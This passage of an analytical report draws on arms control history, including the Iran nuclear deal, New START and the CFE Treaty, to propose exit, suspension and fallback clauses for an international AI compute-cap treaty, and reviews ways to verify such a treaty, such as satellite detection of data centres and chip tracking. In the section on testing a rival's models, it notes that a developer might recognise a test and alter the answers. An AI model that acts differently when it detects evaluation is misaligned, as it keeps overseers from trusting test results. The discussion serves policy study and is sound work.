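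The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes what a reconstruction would have required. Iran would have had to hand over all its records for the unmonitored period. The IAEA would have had to test them for consistency, apply additional checks, and confirm that the sealed recordings from before June 2022 were complete and accurate. Even if all this succeeded, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges with the inventory from before February 2021.

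Inspectors can count the centrifuges a state shows them, but they cannot rule out that it built others while the cameras were off. When Iran's cameras were removed, the IAEA (2022) warned that it could no longer be fully confident that Iran would declare everything made since February 2021. By September 2025, it considered the record of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate impossible to restore (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). AI chips would pose the same problem. If monitoring of a chip factory lapsed for a year, recounting the chips in declared data centres would not reveal how many had gone elsewhere.

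Inspectors kept monitoring Iran's uranium for three more years because the safeguards agreement gave them a separate right to visit the enrichment plants. They were inside one on 11 June 2025, two days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States then joined the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

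The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The agency's standard is to check highly enriched uranium about once a month (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). A year later, the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched stockpile (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

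Satellite images have filled little of this gap. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images do not show what the vehicles carry, so the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The IAEA also does not know exactly where to find an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

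Attempts to restart inspections made some progress in 2025. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and an agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September set out procedures for the other sites. Inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November, Grossi told the IAEA board (2025). But the UN had reimposed sanctions in late September, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted a resolution demanding reports on the stockpile. Further American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 stopped inspections again.

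In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's president said the country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The only inspections in the following quarter were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 19 November 2026). Iran probably still allows those inspections because it has little to lose from them. Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel, and the disputed uranium was not stored there.

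### The cases side by side

| Regime | Rupture | What went first | What persisted, and for how long | Likeliest reason it persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Never ratified; US stopped observing it in 1986 | Readable Soviet test telemetry | Most limits, until 1986 | Limits at first required few sacrifices |
| START I | Lapse in December 2009 | Inspections and data exchanges | Restraint, through a 14-month gap | Both sides wanted the successor |
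| ABM Treaty and START II | US withdrawal in June 2002 | Limits on missile defences, then START II a day later | START I and its inspections, until 2009 | A separate treaty that suited both sides |
| INF Treaty | Violation dispute; US withdrawal in August 2019 | Inspections, on schedule in 2001 | Russia's declared moratorium, until August 2025 | The promise cost Russia little |
| Open Skies | US withdrawal in 2020, Russian in 2021 | Flights over the United States, then over Russia | The treaty among 32 other members | Allies' interest in keeping it |
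| CFE Treaty and Vienna Document | Russian suspension of the CFE Treaty in 2007 | Russia's CFE data and inspections | CFE exchanges among the others until 2023; Russia's part in the Vienna Document for about 15 years | The Vienna Document asked less of Russia |
| Test ban treaty (CTBT) | Never in force; Russia revoked ratification in 2023 | On-site inspections never began | Monitoring stations, still operating | All members use the data |
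| Iran's nuclear deal | US withdrawal in 2018; war in 2025 | Enrichment limits from 2019, extra monitoring from 2021 | Enrichment plant inspections until June 2025; Bushehr into late 2026 | A separate safeguards agreement |

### Why some parts lasted longer

Money explains little about which measures lasted. Monitoring the Iran deal cost about €10 million a year. When access ended in June 2025, the IAEA had pledges covering the extra costs until the following January and 122 inspectors designated for Iran, but it lacked Iran's permission. How much military capability a state must give up to keep a limit is a better guide. The United States accepted SALT II while it could comply by retiring old submarines, and stopped when compliance would have meant giving up forces it wanted. A compute cap could likewise become harder to keep each time a developer had a larger training run ready.

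Some measures may survive because they benefit both sides. This explanation fits the test ban stations and the missile launch notices that outlived New START, but analysts often infer the benefit from the survival. Open Skies flights and New START inspections also benefited both sides, as both governments said for years before giving them up. The explanation helps a drafter only if it can be used to predict which measures a party would still want during a dispute. A party would still want launch notices because they protect the sender too, but not inspections, as Russia showed by objecting to them during the war in Ukraine.

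An agreement with many members can survive after the most important rival stops taking part, as Open Skies did and as the CFE Treaty did between 2007 and 2023. But the Iran deal's limits did not last after the United States left, even though five other powers remained, and the Vienna Document's 57 members could not make Russia explain its troop movements. If China or the United States left an AI agreement, the other members might still maintain a secretariat, technical standards and trained inspectors, but they would have no new way to see into the departed country's data centres.

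Equipment that runs automatically can keep working through neglect and deadlock. Unlike New START's telemetry exchange, the test ban stations do not need a decision each year to keep sending data. But the equipment still depends on the country that hosts it. Iran's cameras ran for 15 months after it had abandoned the deal, then were removed within three days of Iran's request. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several of Russia's test ban stations stopped transmitting for days. Automatic monitors in a data centre would have the same weakness, since the host could unplug them.

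A separate legal basis has the best support of the five. START I survived the end of the ABM Treaty, and Russia took part in the Vienna Document long after it had suspended the CFE Treaty. Iran provides the closest comparison because two agreements applied in the same country, with the same inspectors and the same political dispute. In 2022 Iran had the 27 cameras installed under the nuclear deal removed, but about 40 others stayed in place under the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's list of last verification dates shows the same split. The agency lost access to centrifuge manufacturing, which it had monitored under the deal, in February 2021, but was still checking the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement in May and June 2025.

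Reporting duties were similarly split between the nuclear deal and the safeguards agreement. According to a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the IAEA's mandate to report on the deal ended on 18 October 2025, together with the Security Council resolution behind it. Britain, France, Germany and the United States disputed this legal position. Either way, the IAEA could continue to report under the safeguards agreement, which had no such end date.

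Separate agreements do not always survive. START II was a separate treaty, yet it fell within a day of the ABM Treaty because Russia had made it depend on that treaty. Iran's safeguards agreement survived a diplomatic rupture, but after a military attack Iran suspended cooperation under it in July 2025, although the IAEA insists that no state may do so. The agreement may have lasted partly because Iran could lawfully escape it only by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a much larger step than abandoning a deal that Washington had already left. Dividing an AI agreement into several documents might therefore gain little if leaving all of them were no harder than leaving one.

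Just Security's article offers a more sceptical explanation, that arms control follows geopolitics and cannot override it. It argues that the ambitious agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s became possible because the Cold War was ending, and that New START was designed for a fairly benign period that is now over. This explains well when regimes break down, but less well why Iran kept 40 cameras and removed 27 in the same week, or why Russia left one European agreement 15 years before it stopped supplying data under another. Political relations were the same in each comparison, so something about the measures themselves must have mattered.

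### What a count of 128 agreements adds

A larger sample might help to separate these explanations. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a research sprint in April 2026. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University and sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, at the third they can only consult one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight.

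The largest group of agreements, nearly 40% or about fifty, had no oversight. Independent verification was concentrated in a short period. States concluded 17 new agreements with it in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires trust between adversaries at a time when both are highly vulnerable, and that these conditions no longer exist.

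These figures record what states signed, not how long any measure lasted, so they cannot be used to calculate whether verified agreements survive longer than unverified ones. Tefera and colleagues say that agreements without enforcement mechanisms "offer nothing to slow the collapse", but their counts do not test this, and SALT II's limits survived for years without inspectors or legal force. The categories are also somewhat loose. The article lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although the SALT agreements relied on each side's own satellites. Under New START, the American and Russian governments inspected each other, with no independent body involved.

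Even a direct comparison of how long verified and unverified agreements lasted could mislead. States tend to demand inspections when they fear a rival's weapons, and may forgo inspections when little is at stake. If verified agreements failed more often, the rivalry that led states to demand verification might be the cause. Researchers would have to compare agreements between similarly hostile states over similarly important weapons, and 128 agreements across two centuries would include few such pairs.

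The database could be more useful if it recorded separate end dates for each treaty's limits, data exchanges, inspections, notifications and consultative meetings. Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* shows that the centre already charts treaty withdrawals over time. Wired-Gov's *New START Expiry* (2026) lists the American exits from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and Russia's exit from the CFE Treaty in 2023. But a list of exits would leave out SALT II, START I's lapse and New START's suspension, and would date the CFE Treaty's failure 16 years after Russia stopped admitting inspectors.

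Another analysis of the same 128 agreements, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), names domestic politics as the main constraint, specifically whether anyone at home is willing to accept the burdens of keeping an agreement. This is plausible, since the US Senate's resistance kept SALT II out of force and Russia's parliament wrote the condition that brought down START II. But the analysis acknowledges that the dataset cannot show who at home will do the slow work of making commitments binding, so the claim does not rest on the counts alone.

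### Too few cases for so many causes

Eight cases are too few to separate five explanations, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The explanations also tend to occur together. For example, test ban monitoring is automatic, useful to its members and shared among many states. It is also run by a commission that does not depend on the treaty, because the treaty never entered into force. The monitoring's survival is evidence for all four explanations, so it cannot show which of these features a drafter should copy.

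Hindsight makes the problem worse. Historians remember SALT II and the test ban stations partly because something unexpectedly survived, and routine measures that disappeared unnoticed are less likely to appear in a list like this one. Outcomes are also easy to explain after the fact. If Russia had left the Vienna Document in 2007 together with the CFE Treaty, an analyst could have said that political commitments are too weak to last.

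The cases are also not independent. Moscow is a central party in seven of the eight, and in most of them Washington withdrew from an agreement or failed to ratify one. Some of the apparent patterns may therefore reflect the habits of two governments. For example, Russia often kept a looser commitment after dropping a stricter one, but that is weak evidence of what another state would do. This is a serious gap for AI agreements, which need China as well as the United States. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces, so there is no record of how it treats such a limit after cooperation ends.

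## Writing exit, suspension and fallback clauses

Governments can write almost any rules for ending a treaty, but most use a standard withdrawal clause and leave the rest to general treaty law. That law suits an AI agreement badly because it tends to treat a treaty as a whole, which a state either keeps or leaves. If the parties want parts of the agreement to stop applying one at a time, in an order they have chosen, they have to write that into the text.

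### What the law supplies when a treaty is silent

The default rules for leaving or suspending a treaty are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China and Russia are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. Four of its articles matter most here.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 54 | A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. |
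| 56 | If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give twelve months' notice. |
| 60 | After a material breach of a bilateral treaty, the other party may suspend or end it, in whole or in part. In a multilateral treaty the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and in some cases one of them may suspend it alone. |
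| 62 | A state may leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. |

Article 56 was a compromise. Helfer (2012) writes in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN commission that drafted the rules, proposed in 1963 to sort treaties by type. Under his proposal, a state could leave a treaty on scientific or technical cooperation even if it had no exit clause, but a disarmament treaty would continue indefinitely. Waldock's colleagues could not agree on the lists. An AI agreement that combined a compute cap with joint safety research would have fitted both categories. If it had no exit clause, a government that wanted to leave and a government that wanted to keep the other bound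 would each have a respectable legal argument.

Russia relied on the ideas behind Articles 60 and 62 when it suspended New START in 2023. Its foreign ministry claimed that the United States was in material breach and that American policy amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. The United States rejected both claims, and since no court had jurisdiction, each government acted on its own interpretation. The Vienna Convention normally gives other parties at least three months to object before a state acts on such a claim, but Russia waited a week.

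Article 62 is unlikely to help a state leave an AI treaty. Finke thinks the most likely change of circumstances is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But the article excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty today will have discussed this possibility. A state that wants to be able to leave for that reason needs an explicit right in the treaty.

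A state can also answer a breach with countermeasures. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state may act only against the state that broke its obligation, and only to get it to comply. Except in urgent cases, it must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, allow the injured state to resume the suspended duty later, and end when the other state complies. It cannot involve force, and both states must still follow any dispute procedure they have agreed on.

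Withholding data fits these conditions because a government can hand it over later. Training a model above the compute cap does not fit them well, because the model will still exist after the other side returns to compliance, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A draft should therefore state whether a party may exceed the cap in response to a breach, and which obligations must have been breached.

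### One treaty or several

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty leaves all of it, unless the text or the other parties allow otherwise. If one treaty contains the compute cap, the inspections and the incident warnings, a government that leaves to end the inspections has to give up the warnings too. If each is in a separate agreement, the government can leave one and keep the others. Iran's safeguards agreement could legally outlast the nuclear deal because the two were separate agreements.

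Separate instruments can also have different members. A bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves, whereas a multilateral one normally continues for the rest. The United States and China could put a compute cap in a bilateral treaty and incident warnings in an agreement open to every state, which neither could end alone.

Drafters can undo this separation by linking the instruments. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) notes that a state that leaves the UN's climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. In an AI agreement, the warnings should continue even if the cap ends. Parliaments can also link instruments, as Russia's did with START II, so each instrument should forbid reservations that make it depend on another.

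Separating the parts of an agreement gives up bargaining power. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old world trade agreement, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose agreements formed a "single undertaking". According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, developing countries then had to accept the whole package, including parts they disliked. If AI incident warnings, technical aid and inspections were separate, a state could take the aid and the warnings and refuse the inspectors.

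Much of that bargaining power matters at the start, so one solution is to link entry but not exit. The instruments would come into force on the same day, once each party had ratified all of them, and each would have its own exit clause. Benefits such as access to advanced chips belong in the same instrument as the inspections, so that a state that withdraws from inspections also loses that access.

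### Treaty or political commitment

A signed treaty usually still has to be ratified, which can take years or fail. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between signatures and ratifications for treaties in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. In absolute numbers, the gap was largest for the Arms Trade Treaty, which 33 states had signed but not ratified, although newer UN records put the number at 25. The study found no significant relationship between the gap and a treaty's verification, its compliance mechanisms or whether it was bilateral. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

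The database contains only agreements that states concluded. It leaves out negotiations that failed because a government refused inspections, so it cannot establish that inspections have no political drawbacks.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. Barack Obama's administration avoided the Senate vote by making the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment, which allowed Donald Trump to leave it without a treaty notice period. The Vienna Convention doesn't apply to political commitments, so they have no default rules on exit. If one side stops performing, it breaks no law, and the other side can stop too.

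Incident warnings need less protection than a compute cap, because each government has its own reasons to continue them. They can therefore go in a political commitment, which can start on the day of signature. A treaty can also start them early through provisional application, under which chosen parts take effect before ratification. If the Senate then delayed ratification, the warnings would already be running while the cap and the inspections waited.

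### Duration and renewal

About two-thirds of treaties have a fixed end date, according to a random sample of 146 that Helfer cites. In a July 2026 proposal, Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the compute cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

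If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then after five years a training run at a fixed cap would achieve what took 243 times as much compute at the start. A treaty that relies on its members to keep lowering the cap will leave it unchanged once they stop meeting. The text could instead cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year unless the parties agree on another figure.

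The extension has a similar weakness. Finke's two extra years require the parties' consent, so a rupture in the fifth year would let the agreement expire on schedule. It would be safer for the agreement to continue automatically for two years unless a party objected in writing at least six months before the end date. A hostile government could still object, but a cancelled meeting or a change of ministers would no longer be enough to end the agreement, and the other parties would have at least six months' warning.

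### Withdrawal and notice

A notice period gives the remaining parties time to respond and the departing government time to change its mind. All duties continue until it ends. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), as summarised by Helfer, found that the most common periods are twelve and six months, and that periods are longer in treaties that members would be tempted to break. A compute cap would be such a treaty.

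A long notice period can outlast the government that decides to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year after giving it. The US exit took effect in November 2020, and Huikuri (2023) points out that the country was outside for only 107 days before rejoining under a new president.

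Finke nevertheless proposes only four months for AI. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that was far behind but now has enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the cap before that data centre is ready. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke uses four.

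More generally, the longest safe notice period is the outsider's construction time, minus any delay before members detect the project, minus the time members need to prepare their own training run. The table applies this formula to Finke's figures and to illustrative alternatives.

| Situation | Construction time | When members find out | Members' preparation | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
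| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | As construction starts | None | 4 months |
| Fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 months | As construction starts | None | 12 months |
| Late detection | 4 months | 1 month after the start | 1 month | 2 months |
| Construction twice as fast | 2 months | As construction starts | None | 2 months |
| Both problems together | 2 months | 1 month after the start | 1 month | None |
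| Chip sales monitored | 4 months | 6 months before the start | None | 10 months |

Finke acknowledges that the four months depend on construction times and on members having no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. As the last row shows, monitoring chip sales could improve the notice period more than any change in the wording. If construction became very fast, no notice period would be safe. The treaty could then let members raise the cap to match whatever the outsider could train, while keeping inspections and warnings in place.

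Four months may also be too short if the departing member is the one that races ahead. It already has chips and data centres, so it could begin a large training run on the day its notice expires, and the other members would want as much warning as possible. A draft could normally require twelve months' notice, but only four when a member presents evidence that an outsider is building. It should also require more inspections during the notice period, when a departing state has the most reason to prepare in secret.

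Finke places four months' notice at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so most required longer notice. Those 86 appear to be the treaties with exit clauses in a random sample of 142, most of them bilateral. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had no exit clause, so the percentile is weak evidence about arms control.

Nuclear treaties are a closer comparison, but Finke misstates the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as six months. It is three, as the treaty text quoted by Nielsen and Simpson (2004) shows. According to Finke, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention also required three months' notice, and START I required six. A four-month notice period is therefore slightly longer than several of the main precedents, which helps Finke's case.

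Three other corrections matter less. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Washington and Moscow agreed to extend New START two days before it would have expired, not a month before. Finke also implies that the 2002 treaty on strategic reductions replaced START I, but the 2002 treaty's text, published by Outlook India, states that START I "remains in force". Finke gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 a minimum term of about 14 years but says Japan gave notice after 24 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

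Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. But because of Article 56, omitting it would invite a dispute over whether parties have a right to leave. An explicit ban on leaving would be clearer, though Helfer knows of no international instrument that contains one.

### Suspending part of an agreement

Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to suspension as well as withdrawal, so a state that uses a general right to suspend must suspend the whole treaty unless the text allows partial suspension. Article 60 allows partial suspension, but only after a material breach. A government with a smaller grievance has no lawful way to suspend a single obligation unless the drafters provide one.

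Human rights treaties have long let governments suspend certain rights in a national emergency if they notify the other members, but never others, such as freedom from torture. Helfer reviews two studies of how governments use these clauses. One, covering 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies with strong courts were among the most likely to use them, and that they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that used the clauses usually failed to name the suspended rights and kept renewing the suspensions for years. The other study found that autocracies committed more violations during emergencies, including of rights that the treaties did not let them suspend.

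A list of duties that nobody may suspend therefore restrains some governments much less than others. The list should be short and consist of duties that a government would have its own reasons to perform or that would burden it very little. One possible order for an AI agreement follows.

| Order of suspension | Duty | When a party may suspend it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Joint research and staff visits | At any time, by written notice | Nothing |
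| Second | Inspections | At a named site, for a stated reason, for at most 60 days | Monthly declarations for that site |
| Third | Detailed declarations and reports on training runs | Only if the other side has stopped its own | Published totals twice a year |
| Fourth | The compute cap | Only if another party has exceeded it | Published notice of each run above the cap |
| Never | Incident warnings, non-interference with satellites, preservation of records | Not allowed | Not applicable |

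The cap comes late because it is the purpose of the agreement, but it can't be on the permanent list because no government will stay under a cap for long while its rival trains above it. Preserving records is on the permanent list because it is almost no burden, and because nobody can reconstruct records that a state has destroyed.

The rules should also limit how a party may respond to a suspension. General law allows any proportionate countermeasure, so the United States could stop performing several duties at once in 2023. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so the parties can agree that a state may stop performing only the duty that the other side has stopped performing.

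Suspension should carry an automatic penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members used an emergency clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to raise barriers against imports. They were supposed to compensate their trading partners or accept retaliation, but Helfer reports that both became rare even as use of the clause grew. In an AI agreement, a state that suspended inspections could on the same day lose its right to inspect others and any chip supplies under the agreement, so nobody would have to negotiate a penalty during a dispute.

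### Restarting what has stopped

Article 72 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. This is too vague for an AI agreement, which should prohibit specific acts during suspension, such as deleting the logs of training runs, removing monitoring equipment or moving chips without recording where they went.

Each suspension should end on a fixed date unless the state renews it in writing and gives reasons. New START's pandemic pause had a similar rule, but inspections still did not resume. An end date works better with a timetable of steps that both sides take simultaneously, so that neither has to go first. For example, they could exchange current declarations after 15 days, hand over records covering the suspension after 30, and admit inspectors to an agreed list of sites after 60.

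A state that exceeded the cap during the gap would incriminate itself by handing over the records, and it would still be legally responsible for the breach. The agreement could waive sanctions for small excesses that a state declares within the first 30 days. The waiver would have to exclude large excesses, because otherwise a government could suspend inspections, train the model it wanted and then avoid sanctions by declaring the breach.

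Article 68 also lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the exit takes effect, as South Africa and Gambia both did after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court. North Korea shows how a state can abuse this right. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then halted its withdrawal just before it took effect. In 2003 it declared that it was leaving at once, as if the old notice had only been on hold. An AI treaty should state that a revoked notice is void and that any later notice starts the full notice period again.

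### A specimen fallback clause

A fallback measure is one that continues or begins when the main agreement stops working. The following clause could go in a treaty, though a short separate instrument would be better. The numbers are placeholders.

> **If cooperation stops**
>
> 1. This article takes effect when a party suspends any duty under the main agreement, gives notice of withdrawal, or refuses two inspections in a row. It also takes effect if the main agreement expires. No vote or finding is necessary.
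> 2. For the next three years, each party will:
>    (a) warn the others within 24 hours of any serious AI incident that could affect them;
>    (b) publish, every March and September, the number of AI chips on its territory and the size of its largest training run;
>    (c) not interfere with the others' satellites or other lawful remote monitoring; and
>    (d) preserve every record that inspectors would have had the right to see.
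> 3. These duties continue for the full three years even if a party leaves the main agreement.
> 4. If one party stops performing a duty in paragraph 2(b), another may stop performing the same duty towards it. No party may stop performing any other duty in paragraph 2 in response to a breach.
> 5. If the joint council does not set a figure that the main agreement requires, the figure in the annex applies.
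> 6. Any party may propose a restart. The parties will then follow the timetable in the annex.

Paragraph 1 depends on events that everyone can observe, because if it required a finding of breach, the parties would first argue about who was at fault. Paragraph 5 sets a default figure, which New START's telemetry exchange lacked.

Paragraph 3 has a precedent in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. Its rules "shall continue to apply" to existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, as IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* explains. But investors can take a former member to arbitration, while only other governments could enforce an AI clause. Italy, France and Germany also all left the treaty despite the 20-year commitment. The clause will therefore hold only if its duties are light enough that a hostile government would keep performing them.

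### Does planning for collapse invite it?

Critics can fairly argue that such a clause makes leaving easier, since warnings and published totals would continue. A second problem, which Helfer describes, is that states put less effort into complying when they expect their partners to leave. Under a compute cap, a government that doubted its partners would stay might keep a large training run ready to start.

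An exit clause works like insurance. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept stricter limits. This matters for AI because governments would be accepting limits on a technology whose value in five years nobody can predict.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) compared 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. This supports making exit orderly rather than easy, because a long notice period delays exit for every member, including the state deciding whether to sign. The evidence is thin, however, because only about a dozen of the agreements (roughly 2%) required more than twelve months' notice, and signing an environmental agreement is a much smaller step than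 accepting a limit on AI.

Evidence for the objection is also weak. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5%, had any. Exit clauses are common, so having one rarely leads states to leave. However, the count doesn't compare easy exits with hard ones, and most of those treaties required less of states than a compute cap would.

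Leaving a treaty also makes it harder for a state to reach later agreements, and no fallback clause removes this effect. Schmidt used data on all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This may matter little to a government that believes it is about to win a race for advanced AI.

None of these studies examined a fallback clause, so the choice rests mostly on judgement. The objection is strongest against clauses that preserve benefits for the state that leaves, such as chip supplies or access to others' inspection data. Those benefits should end when the state stops cooperating. The objection is much weaker against incident warnings, because ending them would endanger the states that stayed as well as the one that left.

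## Choosing AI verification methods by how much they need the other side

A fallback clause can require a hostile government to publish its chip count, but other governments still need a way to check the figure. Most methods researchers have proposed for checking compliance with an AI agreement depend on the monitored state to admit an inspector, hand over a record or leave a device plugged in. Before choosing a method, drafters should ask how much of it would still work if that state stopped helping.

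### What the checker has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that a state trained and used its declared models as it described, that those models obey the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheating state needs to defeat only one of these checks, and it will choose the weakest. If the search for hidden data centres would catch a violation 20% of the time, and the other three checks would each catch one 90% of the time, a careful cheat has about a 20% chance of being caught.

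Verifying that something does not exist is especially hard. Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by examining it, but no visit can rule out a secret run elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the field's main challenges. Declarations alone do little to solve the problem, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

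### Looking in from outside

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a site must be to stand out. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

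Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. This was a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but it did not involve a government trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a site of 10,000 chips, and perhaps even one of 100,000. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre holds AI chips.

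Electricity records can reveal a data centre because its demand stays high and steady day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses have a similar pattern, so analysts need other evidence to tell them apart from data centres. The greater difficulty is that the local utility has to supply the records. Infrared satellite images are a rough substitute, since a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature around the clock.

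National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computer networks. They may learn about a secret project that no satellite could detect, and IAEA nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from these agencies. But the method is adversarial, and an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source. Countries with weaker agencies would have to trust the stronger ones.

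A government can also test a rival's released models. If the weights (the numbers in a trained model) can be downloaded, the tester can run the model privately. If the model can be used only over the internet, the developer might recognise the test and alter the answers, as Baker and colleagues point out. Either way, the tests miss any model the rival keeps for its own use, and they do not show how a model was trained. They therefore establish only a minimum for what the rival can do, not the maximum that an agreement limiting AI needs.

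### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Their main reason is distributed training, in which data centres in different places train the same model. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even if splitting the chips made training 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it.

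Chips are easier to track when they are first made because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to a registered data centre.

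Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An agreement would have to start with a large effort to find existing chips while states were still willing to help.

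*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to check where a chip has gone. The simplest is to compare licences, invoices and shipping records, but smugglers can forge these. Another is to ask the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard if the chip had left the country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so an occasional request would cause little disruption.

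A third method uses signal travel time to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most about 1,000 kilometres each way through optical fibre. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner may have sent the signal by a roundabout route. The method also fails while chips are in transit or storage, and an owner who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

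Avellar and Grunewald rate returns and signal timing as highly effective, but assess both mainly as tools against smuggling. A government that controls the buildings, the networks and the customs service has more ways to cheat than a smuggler. Drafters of an agreement between states should expect both methods to perform worse than these ratings suggest.

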